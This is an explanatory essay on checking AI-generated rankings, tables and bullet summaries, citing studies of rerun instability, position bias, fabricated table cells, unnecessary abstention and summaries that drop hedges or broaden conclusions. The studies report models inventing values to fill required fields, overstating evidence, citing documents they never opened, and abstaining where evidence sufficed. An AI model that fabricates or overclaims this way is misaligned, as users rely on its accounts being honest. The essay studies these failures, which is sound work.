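Some lists don't divide into clear tiers. If R had scored 7.3, it would be within 1.59 points of every other product, and its range of ranks would be 1 to 5. P and Q would still be clearly better than S and T, but R could belong with either pair. A line above or below R would imply a difference that the data don't support, so it would be better to print each product's range of ranks.

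The same method shows how much a guess, like the one about air purifier E, can add to the uncertainty in other items' ranks. If T's score in the original five were little more than a guess, with a standard error of 2, the margin for any comparison with T would rise to about 5.7, and T could rank anywhere from first to fifth. The ranges for P, Q and R would widen from 1–3 to 1–4, even though they were measured just as well as before, because T might be better than all of them.

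### What happens when a user asks again

An AI assistant that recommends five products seldom has a score for each, let alone a standard error, but a user can check whether it gives the same list twice. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions that call for a list to the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, without logging in. The questions covered facts, health, science, local matters and products. They asked each question 50 times per engine from Germany and 50 times from the United States, which gave 60,000 responses. A language model extracted the lists, and two people who checked 180 of them found no errors in the first item.

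Two answers to the same question, from the same engine and country, put different items first 32% of the time. On average, 60% of the items that appeared in either list appeared in both. Which items appeared and how they were ordered varied partly independently. In 41% of the pairs that disagreed about first place, both lists contained both first-place items, so the engine had often found both but ranked them differently. Among pairs with exactly the same items, 8% disagreed about which came first.

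For each combination of question, engine and country, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues defined the leader as the item that most often came first. In about seven out of ten combinations, the leader was at least 40 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, and eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. In about one in twelve, the gap was 10 points or less. Eight runs were enough to identify these close leaders only 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss between the top two would, and 25 runs were enough only 60% of the time. Earlier research recommended seven or eight runs for monitoring whether a brand appears at all, but that is too few to determine which of two close rivals usually comes first.

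A rough calculation shows why extra runs help so slowly. Suppose that only two items ever come first, and that their shares differ by $g$. After $n$ runs, the expected lead is $gn$, while chance moves the lead by about $\sqrt{n}$. A 95% chance of identifying the true leader therefore requires

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645}{g}\right)^2.$$

It takes about 270 runs to distinguish a 55% to 45% split from an even one, and about 1,700 for a split of 52% to 48%. For someone choosing a product, learning that one item comes first 52% of the time isn't worth 1,700 runs, so reporting the split is more useful than naming a winner.

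Switching engines changed the answers more than asking the same engine again. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every answer. Perplexity never listed it, and named the same three other sports every time. Differences between questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how stable the lists were, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Questions that called for opinions produced less stable lists than factual ones. Someone who wants to know how stable a particular ranking is therefore has to rerun that question rather than rely on an average.

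In January 2026, the marketing researcher Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai published a study of how often AI tools repeat their recommendation lists. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that 600 volunteers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI 12 requests for brands or products. The chance of getting the same list twice was below 1 in 100, and the chance of getting it in the same order was closer to 1 in 1,000. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* gives the number of runs as 2,961 and describes Gumshoe.ai as an AI tracking startup, so one of the researchers had a commercial interest in how people measure AI answers.

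Exact repetition is a harsh test, because swapping the last two items in a list of ten makes it count as different, just as replacing every item would. The study also found more stability than its headline figures suggest, since some brands appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers to a given kind of request, though their positions varied. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a clear leader for most of their questions, so Search Engine Land's conclusion that positions in AI answers are effectively meaningless is too strong as a general rule. It may be fair for large markets with many similar products, where Fishkin and O'Donnell found the most variation.

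Asking assistants to rank by stated criteria can make their lists agree less. Motger, Franch and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, found this with ten language models that recommended mobile apps, though they had expected explicit criteria to bring the recommendations closer together. One possible reason is that each model must still decide how well an app meets a criterion such as ease of use, and on what evidence.

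### How the order of the input affects the ranking

Some of this instability comes from the order in which a model receives its candidates. Many recommendation systems first retrieve a set of items and then have a language model rank them. The set has no natural order, but the prompt must list the items in some sequence. If that sequence affects the ranking, the model has *position bias*.

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, isolated this effect using films and books. They gave three small open models the same candidates in 20 different orders. They read each ranking from the probabilities the model assigned to the candidates instead of sampling text, so the same input always produced the same ranking. Any change in the output therefore had to come from the order of the input.

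When the models ranked the same 25 candidates from shuffled inputs, agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 depending on the model and the dataset. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so shuffling the input reversed between 15% and 21% of all pairs. The models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants, which may be more or less sensitive to input order.

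Averaging the rankings from three shuffled inputs reduced the reversals to between 10% and 14%. Another method has the model choose its top candidate, removes that candidate, shuffles the rest and repeats. It reduced reversals to between 8% and 12%, but took 25 passes through the model instead of one. A third method, which tries to correct statistically for position, was the best at putting an item the user later chose into the top five. But it was by far the least stable, with $\tau$ below 0.13, so two of its rankings disagreed on almost half of all pairs. A system can therefore put good items near the top but order them almost arbitrarily.

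Busch-Geertsema and colleagues studied finished products without access to their internal workings, so they could not tell how much of the variation came from position bias, web searches or random choices during writing. Even when two ChatGPT answers used the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists differed somewhat.

### Why a repeatable order can still be wrong

Rerunning a question reveals only the errors that change from one run to the next. Averaging an item's position over $n$ runs shrinks the part of the error that varies between runs roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but has no effect on the part that every run shares. If an assistant always relies on the same seller's page for purifier C, it can report 15 minutes in all 50 runs without anyone having tested the product, so the agreement between runs is not independent evidence for the figure.

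The Karnataka question shows how little repetition can settle. Each engine was completely consistent about Kambala, but they disagreed about whether it belonged in the list at all. No number of further runs would show which list was better, and somebody would have to look up the sports. (All three lists might consist of genuine folk sports, in which case the mistake would be to read any of them as a top three.)

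Perfect repeatability may be a side effect of the test set-up. Each model that Bito and colleagues tested would give the same ranking every time for a fixed input, but would change it if the candidates were shuffled. A developer who checks a ranking by rerunning an identical prompt with randomness switched off would therefore find no instability, even if the order were arbitrary.

A changing answer does not prove error either. An assistant that names a different best board game each time it is asked may be choosing among several good ones, but it has no basis for putting one of them first.

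Similarly, rank intervals in league tables account for random error in the scores, but not for a score that measures the wrong thing. The American hospital rankings that depended almost entirely on reputation could have had very narrow intervals and still given patients little information about their chances of survival.

### Choosing what to report

Before running any statistics, it helps to ask what the order is supposed to measure. A laboratory could test which item is "fastest at clearing smoke", but it can't test which is "best" until somebody decides what counts. If nobody can name the quantity being ranked, the items belong in an unnumbered list. Otherwise, the list should show only as much order as the checks support.

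| Result of the checks | What to report |
|---|---|
| Items come and go between runs | How often each item appears, such as "in 41 of 50 runs" |
| The items stay but first place changes | How often each comes first, such as "26 runs" and "24 runs" |
| Measured scores fall into clearly separate groups | Tiers, with no order inside them |
| Measured scores form overlapping groups | A range of ranks for each item |
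| Nobody has measured what the order depends on | No order, and a sentence explaining why |

The first two kinds of report describe the assistant's behaviour, not the products, so "first in 26 of 50 runs" does not mean that an item has a 52% chance of being the best. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend reporting, for each engine, how often an item appears and how often it comes first, with the uncertainty of each figure. Someone monitoring a brand's visibility needs those figures, but a person buying a purifier needs measurements of purifiers and can use the reruns only as a warning that the order is unsettled.

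Leaving out ranks has drawbacks. Abramo and colleagues worry that universities may try less hard to improve if a report says only that most of them are indistinguishable from the average. They also point out that a government that divides money in proportion to performance has no better figure to use than the measured score, however uncertain it is. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither requires numbered positions. A report can print the scores with their margins, which decision-makers can still use.

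The checks would remove most of the order from the list of air purifiers. Suppose the four laboratory results for A have a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the single test of B is about as variable. A's average of 12 minutes then has a standard error of 0.5, and B's 14 minutes has one of 1. For this one comparison, the margin is $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.2$ minutes, slightly more than the 2 minutes between them, so even the two tested products are too close to rank. The assistant could list A and B together as independently tested, and put C, D and E, without numbers, under a separate heading for products no laboratory has tested.

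## Checking the cells of tables and dashboards

Removing the ranks from the purifier list gets rid of the unsupported order, but D and E still have times that nobody measured. A table would add more such figures. Suppose the user asks for a table comparing the five products by smoke-clearing time, noise, price, filter cost and warranty. It needs 25 values, one for each property of each product. The user chose those properties because they would be useful, without knowing whether anyone had published the figures.

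A writer describing the same products in a paragraph could leave out product D's noise level. In a table, leaving it out creates an empty cell, which the writer will be tempted to fill. A cell that only fits "48 dB" also has no room for a note that the figure comes from a similar model.

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) calls this effect "completion pressure" in software that extracts data from documents. The system it describes queries a language model twice. The first query asks for the value of each required field, and the model tends to return something whether or not the document contains it. The second asks the model to list whatever it finds in the document. If only the first query produces a value for a field, the system lowers its confidence in that value.

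### Thirteen models and a question nobody could answer

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how much the answer format itself leads models to invent values. He wrote forty social media posts, each with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text, and asked thirteen models how people were reacting. The input didn't contain that information, so any concrete description of the reaction was fabricated.

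The post and the question stayed the same while the answer format changed. In the first format, the models wrote two to four sentences of prose. In the second, they filled in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields for software to read. Every field accepted an *abstention value*, an entry that let the models decline to answer. Fixed-choice fields used "insufficient evidence", and the rest used null, JSON's marker for no value. The third format required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote, with no way to abstain.

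| Model | Fabricated in prose | In JSON with an abstention value | In JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Each percentage for a single model comes from 40 trials, except that Opus had 53 in each JSON format. GPT-5.5 fabricated once in prose, never in the JSON format that let it abstain, and every time in the JSON format that did not.

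The 100% is partly a result of the design, because the fixed list of sentiments had no true option and any model that returned valid JSON had to fabricate. A model could avoid fabricating only by breaking the format, which Haiku did in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. The last column therefore measures whether a model returns an invalid reply rather than a false one. Refusing also has a drawback, because a program that expects JSON will treat a prose explanation as a crash.

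A second test shows which fields lead a model to invent answers. Usman wrote twenty customer-support tickets with details such as priority and number of previous contacts, but with a note that nobody had transcribed the call. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, typically "frustrated". It invented complaints in three trials but never invented a quotation, writing instead that no quote was available. A free-text field can hold a disclaimer like this, but a fixed list can hold only its own entries, so the model disclosed the missing information in the quotation field but not in the sentiment field. A column of star ratings or yes/no answers has the same defect. A column that accepts only numbers probably does too, though PhantomFill did not include one.

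The three Claude models invented nothing about these customers in any format, although Sonnet had invented the reactions to posts in at least 90% of trials. A model's record on one kind of table is thus a poor guide to how it will handle another. When the fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned JSON of its own design with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program can at least read. When the tickets included a transcript, all three Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly.

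### Why most models ignored the abstention value

If the format were the whole problem, an abstention value should solve it. It did for GPT-5.5, and Opus used it in 91% of trials. The nine open-weight models still fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials. (Gemma4 26B did abstain 40% of the time, so Usman's statement that all nine ignored the option is slightly too strong.)

Usman then ran five of these models with *constrained decoding*, which blocks any output that would break the required format. This guaranteed that the models could select the abstention value. In about 200 outputs, they never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, but they used it 12 times for how controversial the post was. He concludes that they abstained only where it didn't mean giving up an answer. All 12 cases came from two of the five models, which shows that at least those two could produce the value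 but is weak evidence for a general pattern.

The prose results suggest a simpler explanation, that models don't choose "insufficient evidence" because they fail to detect that the evidence is missing. Eight of the nine open-weight models fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, where there was no form to fill in. Qwen3.5 2B fabricated in every trial of all three formats, and Sonnet fabricated slightly less in JSON than in prose.

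Usman writes that the form causes hallucination. That fits GPT-5.5, which detected the gap but had no way to record it without an abstention value. It doesn't fit most of the smaller models, and adding an abstention value to a table will help them little. A language model judged the prose answers while a program scored the JSON, so differences of a few points between formats may come from the scoring, but the scoring can't explain a jump from 2% to 100%.

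Telling the models not to infer sentiment did not remove the need for an abstention value. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. But with required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models Usman tried, in ten trials each. One model, Phi-4, went from fabricating every time to entering null every time.

He attributes this to developers training models to treat the format as a strict rule and abstention as only a preference. Within the Claude family, the smallest model refused, the middle one fabricated and the largest mostly refused, so size does not explain the differences.

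### When a model abstains too often

A model could avoid all fabrication by writing "insufficient evidence" in every cell, so a test also has to count unnecessary abstentions. Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) counted them in *EviBench*, using 3,182 questions about products in Chinese shopping livestreams, with evidence that included images, video, speech and product descriptions. They removed some sources and edited some descriptions to contradict the others, so that models should abstain on 668 questions and could still answer the other 2,514. Each reply was a JSON record with an abstention field and a field for the state of the evidence.

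| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should not | Named the evidence state correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 16.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 20.2% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 19.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | 21.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 15.9% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

As in PhantomFill, the leading models generally used the abstention field when they should have, and the smaller open models rarely did. The two Qwen models abstained more often when the evidence was sufficient than when it was not, so trusting their abstentions would have been worse than ignoring them.

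Even GPT-5.5's abstentions need checking. Its rates work out to about 648 correct abstentions and 407 unnecessary ones, so the evidence supported an answer for nearly four in ten of the entries it marked "insufficient evidence". That share would be lower in a table with more questions that the evidence can't answer.

GPT-5.5 chose the right answer 86.8% of the time, more than any other model, but correctly labeled the state of the evidence only 38.5% of the time. This gap may partly be due to how the labels were defined. Shan and colleagues used "missing" for questions where a source was absent but the remaining evidence was enough, and more than half of the questions were of this kind. A model that called them "supported" would be wrong by the benchmark's definitions but would not mislead a buyer much. Anyone who asks a model to label its own cells should therefore define the labels precisely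 and not assume that a correct cell has a correct label.

Training can make models better at abstaining. Shan and colleagues trained models first on worked examples, then on pairs of inputs with the same question but different evidence. For Qwen3-Omni-30B, correct abstentions rose from 23% to 89%, and unnecessary ones fell from 27% to 11%. Most of the gain came from the worked examples. Another model reached 99% correct abstention but still abstained on 27% of the questions it could have answered.

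### Facts that go wrong only in a table

A model may also fill a cell wrongly even if it gives the right value when asked for it separately. Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *RelationalFactQA*, asked models to produce tables from memory. One table of American counties gave the area of Maricopa County, Arizona, as 8,500 square miles, but the model gave the correct figure of 9,224 when asked about that county alone. The researchers also found that accuracy for a given column fell steadily from 100% to 20% as the number of columns rose from one to fifty, wherever the column was in the table.

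Their full benchmark has 696 questions, whose answers average 27 rows and 5 columns. The best of nine models, GPT-4.1, scored only 0.247 out of 1 for getting whole rows right. This was partly because of the answers' width and partly because most questions also required the model to work out which rows met a condition. GPT-4.1's combined score for cells and rows was 0.85 on the ten questions without conditions, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 on questions with them. The scoring was lenient and accepted numbers within 10% of the true value, so it would have counted the figure for Maricopa, which is about 8% too low, as correct.

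Newer models with web access do better at finding the rows, but still often fail to fill them in correctly. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty AI systems on building 228 tables from Korean web pages. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 out of 100 for listing the right rows and 53.7 for rows with every cell correct. It got 19.3% of tables entirely right. Extra searching didn't reliably help. The system that searched most, averaging 66 tool calls per table, had almost the lowest score for complete rows.

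Longer tables were no harder than short ones. Across all the systems, the score for complete rows was 35.4 for tables of 8 to 15 rows and 35.0 for those with more than 30. Width mattered more. GPT-5.5 fell from 58.9 on the easiest tables, which typically had three columns, to 48.1 on the hardest, which typically had seven. The hardest tables also combined two lists, such as every province in each of two elections. Part of the fall occurs because a wide row has more cells that can be wrong, but Jeong found that individual cells also became less accurate. Some of the wrong cells may call for facts the systems could not find at all, unlike the area of Maricopa County.

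In a closer look at three of the systems, free-text cells were the least accurate, at 49%, and dates the most accurate, at 58%. Free text produced the honest answers in PhantomFill, but that test covered cells for which no evidence existed, and free text leaves room to say so. It also offers more ways to get a cell wrong when a specific answer does exist, as in this comparison.

Software that checks only the format will miss wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) asked models to extract data from supplied material. GPT-5.4 followed the required format 99% of the time, but only 80% of its values matched the reference exactly, and 47% of its records were perfect. Exact matching is strict, and counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American". *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with images. The strongest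 models followed the format more than 95% of the time but got at most about 19% of records entirely right.

### One dashboard figure from four kinds of data

Dashboards add another problem, because one figure may summarise many cells the reader never sees. For example, a city might monitor smoke in ten schools and show the average level of fine particles on a single tile. The numbers below are invented.

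| Schools | Source of the value | Average (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sensor readings from the past hour | 30 |
| 3 | A model's estimate from outdoor air | 15 |
| 2 | Yesterday's last reading, before the smoke arrived | 6 |
| 1 | No data | – |

The average over the nine schools with a value is

$$\frac{4 \times 30 + 3 \times 15 + 2 \times 6}{9} \approx 20.$$

The tile would show 20, although no current sensor reading supports a number that low. It would show 18 if the software counted the missing school as zero. The words "updated one minute ago" might be true of the page but not of the two old readings.

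Using only the current readings gives 30, but the four schools with working sensors may not be typical. A range shows how much remains unknown. If the level in each of the other six schools could be anywhere from 5 to 50, the true average lies between

$$\frac{120 + 6 \times 5}{10} = 15 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{120 + 6 \times 50}{10} = 42.$$

"30 at the four schools measured this hour; no current reading at six" would fit on most tiles and give a head teacher much more information than "20". It also shows the status of the underlying cells, which an average hides. *From assistant to collaborator*, a systematic review of AI in kidney care, similarly entered "not reported" where a study left something out, and kept those entries out of every calculation.

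A total can be wrong even if every row behind it is right, because other rows may be missing. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on extracting data from business documents. Their own company's product, one of the 14, came first. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. On long documents, systems lost points mostly by leaving out whole records, not by misreading them. A dashboard tile that summed a fund's holdings from such an extract would show too low a total, and checking the rows present would not reveal why.

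An AI system can also introduce errors when it copies good data into its final display. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* describes a travel assistant that turned flight data into tables and could change times, shorten names or cut off rows without any error message. When an AI system assembles a dashboard, someone therefore has to check the original data and compare the displayed figures with it.

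### A check in five steps

The order of these steps matters, because the first two prevent some of the errors that the others look for.

1. **List the required fields.** Multiply rows by columns to see how many facts the table demands, and drop any column that nobody will use. Then mark every fixed-choice or number-only field that has no abstention value. Usman suggests having software flag required fixed-choice fields of this kind automatically.

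2. **Allow abstention.** "None", "not applicable" and "insufficient evidence" need separate entries. For hospital discharge summaries, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) uses 17 three-state fields to record whether the notes document particular events and needs. With only yes and no, a patient who had no falls would look the same as one whose notes never mention falls. To find out whether the model will use the option, add an imaginary product to the request. If its row comes back full, the model is probably inventing values elsewhere too. A product with well-published figures tests for the opposite fault, unnecessary abstention.

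3. **Mark each cell as observed, inferred or missing.** An observed cell needs a source that contains the value, and an inferred one needs a short account of how the writer got it. The general-purpose models and coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested gave no source locations unless asked. Even the best specialised product scored only 85% for giving a correct value with the right page, and 46% for locating the exact words. A model may also label a value "observed" when it actually remembered it. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed familiar facts in the tables it supplied to models, and its results suggest that they sometimes answered from memory instead. "Observed" does not mean reliable, either. Purifier C's 15 minutes is an observed value, but it comes from the seller.

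4. **Ask again about a sample of cells, one at a time.** Use a new conversation without the table, and include cells from every column, because some columns are harder than others. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o, an older model, extracted 82% of background details from medical studies without error, but only 64% of outcomes. If the two answers differ, look up the source instead of assuming that the second is right. If 20 randomly chosen cells all match, up to about 14% of the whole table could still fail the same test, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. Matching answers can also share a mistake. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports about 80% accuracy for single models and 94% where two different models agreed, but the cells on which models agree may simply be the easier ones.

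5. **Inspect any column that is suspiciously full.** Estimate how often sources publish that kind of figure, and compare this with the share of cells that contain one. If makers publish a noise level for about 70% of purifiers, and independently of one another, the chance that all ten in a table have one is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. As in *Beyond Logprobs*, it helps to ask the model separately what noise figures the sources contain, without giving it a row to fill for each product. Any value that appears only in the table needs a source. The original purifier list would have failed this check at once, because it gave five smoke-clearing times although laboratories had tested only two of the products.

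## Checking bullet summaries against their sources

A model that summarises research in bullets can mislead by leaving out phrases such as "possible", "among adults with asthma" or "a later study found otherwise". These are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them. The model has less reason to invent anything in a bullet than in a table cell, because a bullet has room for a phrase such as "in one small trial".

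### How often hedges disappear

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured this loss in medical records. In 1,200 documents, they used software to find 9,184 phrases that indicate how sure a clinician was of a finding, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then summarised the documents for other clinicians. The models kept 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those, 43% to 46% had the original level of certainty, while 38% to 42% had become definite, with "possible pneumonia" changed to "pneumonia", for example. Only about 2% became more tentative. The models did somewhat worse when they rewrote the documents in plain language for patients.

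Instructing the models to preserve hedged statements raised the share of findings that kept their original certainty in the summaries to between 56% and 63%, but 24% to 29% still became definite. The models probably drop hedges for some reason other than misunderstanding them, since Gemini, when asked directly, assigned 78% of hedged phrases to the correct level of certainty out of five.

About 35% of the phrases were firm denials such as "no pneumonia", so these percentages combine lost hedges with lost denials.

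Counting hedges can also exaggerate the loss. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos had fewer hedges overall than the transcripts, but more formal ones. Some of the missing hedges were ordinary spoken hesitation, which may have told viewers little about the evidence.

### When a summary claims more than the paper

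A summary can keep every "may" and "suggests" and still apply a result to more people than its source does. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this problem in 4,900 summaries by ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and 600 summarised full medical articles.

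They coded a text as *generalised* if any of its claims about results did at least one of these things:

- described a whole category without saying how much of it the result covers, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study
- recommended an action, such as offering a therapy to patients

All other texts were *restricted*. Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them with good agreement.

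One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a conclusion about safety.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the texts using odds, the share of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the share without one. The odds for the models' summaries of abstracts were about twice those for the abstracts themselves. For the models' summaries of full articles, the odds were 6.72 times those for the articles (95% confidence interval 4.22 to 10.71) and 4.85 times (3.06 to 7.70) those for summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did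 not differ reliably from the articles. The full-article comparisons cover GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but none of the Claude models, which generalised least when summarising abstracts.

Odds ratios can sound more dramatic than the shares behind them. Among 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a generalised conclusion, compared with 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries. The ratio of the odds is

$$\frac{0.89/0.11}{0.20/0.80} \approx 32,$$

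although 89% is only about four and a half times 20%.

The models produced these summaries in response to a plain request, a request to work step by step, or a request not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Generalised conclusions, 100 medical abstracts (originals: 20%) | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
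| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude. Overall, it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may backfire in the same way as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The request also didn't mention scope. Du and colleagues told the models what to preserve, which helped, although the two studies used different models and measures.

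Some of the generalisations in this study would not mislead anyone. One summary had "does not" where the abstract had "did not" significantly increase extra heartbeats, in a sentence about caffeinated coffee. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this change the same as leaving out a drug's dose, and they did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Their percentages therefore show how often models widened a conclusion, and the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is probably smaller.

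Models may broaden claims partly because they find broad claims more credible than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models including ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated broad scientific conclusions as more credible than laypeople or experts did.

### Newer models

A later comparison, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, was more favourable. It tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on summaries of up to 300 words. But the only source was an expert consensus on knee rehabilitation. The experts had already weighed the evidence, so the models had less opportunity to present strong and weak findings as equal.

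In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett gave seven AI systems a harder task, writing research reports from many documents. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence that supported it, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially stronger than its evidence.

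Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some reports combined results that nobody had tested together. One took three techniques that can each make a model cheaper to run in certain settings, and concluded that using all three ensures fast responses even at the largest scale.

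The systems often cited documents they hadn't opened. On one set of questions, Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, and both relied mainly on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again, giving them the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
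|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The absolute percentages may be too high, because a human rater gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge flagged. The improvement is easier to trust because the same judge scored every version.

Attaching a quotation to each claim isn't enough, because the quotation may not fully support it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions about clinical guidelines, asking them to support each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. GPT-5 mini did best, with 78%. Across all the models, 87% of the shortfalls were details missing from the quotation. Another 9% were overstated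 recommendations, such as "must" where the quotation said "should", and 4% were recommendations applied to too many people. Fewer than 1% were associations presented as causes.

Another model searched the sections that Opus had read and found enough further evidence to raise the share of supported claims from 37% to 85%. A reviewer who rejects every claim with an incomplete quotation would therefore reject many that the source supports.

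### Overconfidence in the abstract

A faithful summary can still be overconfident if the text it summarises is. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the model GPT-OSS 120B to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly authors claimed their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the journals. The abstract had the highest in some journals and the conclusions in others. Ratings differed little between sections in the humanities and social science journals.

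All the journals came from one publisher, and Thelwall used only one model. The model also had access to the whole article when it rated the abstract, so the study does not directly show how confident the model would be after reading the abstract alone.

Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. Peters and Chin-Yee found that 54% of the 200 abstracts they used already contained generalised conclusions before any model summarised them.

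### Are bullets worse than paragraphs?

None of these studies compared bullets with prose, so they do not show that the format itself removes hedges. A direct test would have one model summarise the same papers in bullets and in paragraphs, then compare how many hedges remain in each. Both formats would need the same word limit, because otherwise the test would mostly measure the effect of brevity.

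Critics of bullets often point to the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing 81.9 seconds into its flight. While Columbia was in orbit, Boeing engineers prepared three slide briefings for NASA managers about the possible damage. The managers concluded that the foam had not endangered the mission. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

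Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, analysed the slides in *The Columbia Evidence*, an article on his website. It describes important findings buried in subheadings and data squeezed into table cells. The heading of one slide suggested that the test data were reassuringly conservative. Only the last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the test.

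The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found it easy to see how a senior manager could read this slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation." It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers.

There are good reasons not to blame the slides' format too much. Design Observer (2003) criticised Tufte for again blaming bad information design, and quoted his remark that the slides "indicated no danger from foam hitting the wing". If the engineers' conclusion was too optimistic, a clear paragraph stating it could have reassured the managers just as much. The engineers were also working in a crisis and, according to *Response to PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, had prepared the slides in two or three days.

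The Board traced the accident to much more than a slide. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA had gradually come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem, so its managers were ready to believe that this strike was harmless too.

Tufte, in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, replies that two review boards saw hundreds of NASA slide decks and both preferred technical reports. Their preference is informed judgement, not a test of the same facts in two formats. The slides also had several levels of indentation rather than a flat list, with the decisive comparison near the bottom. This layout made the most important weakness look like a detail, rather than making all the evidence look equally strong.

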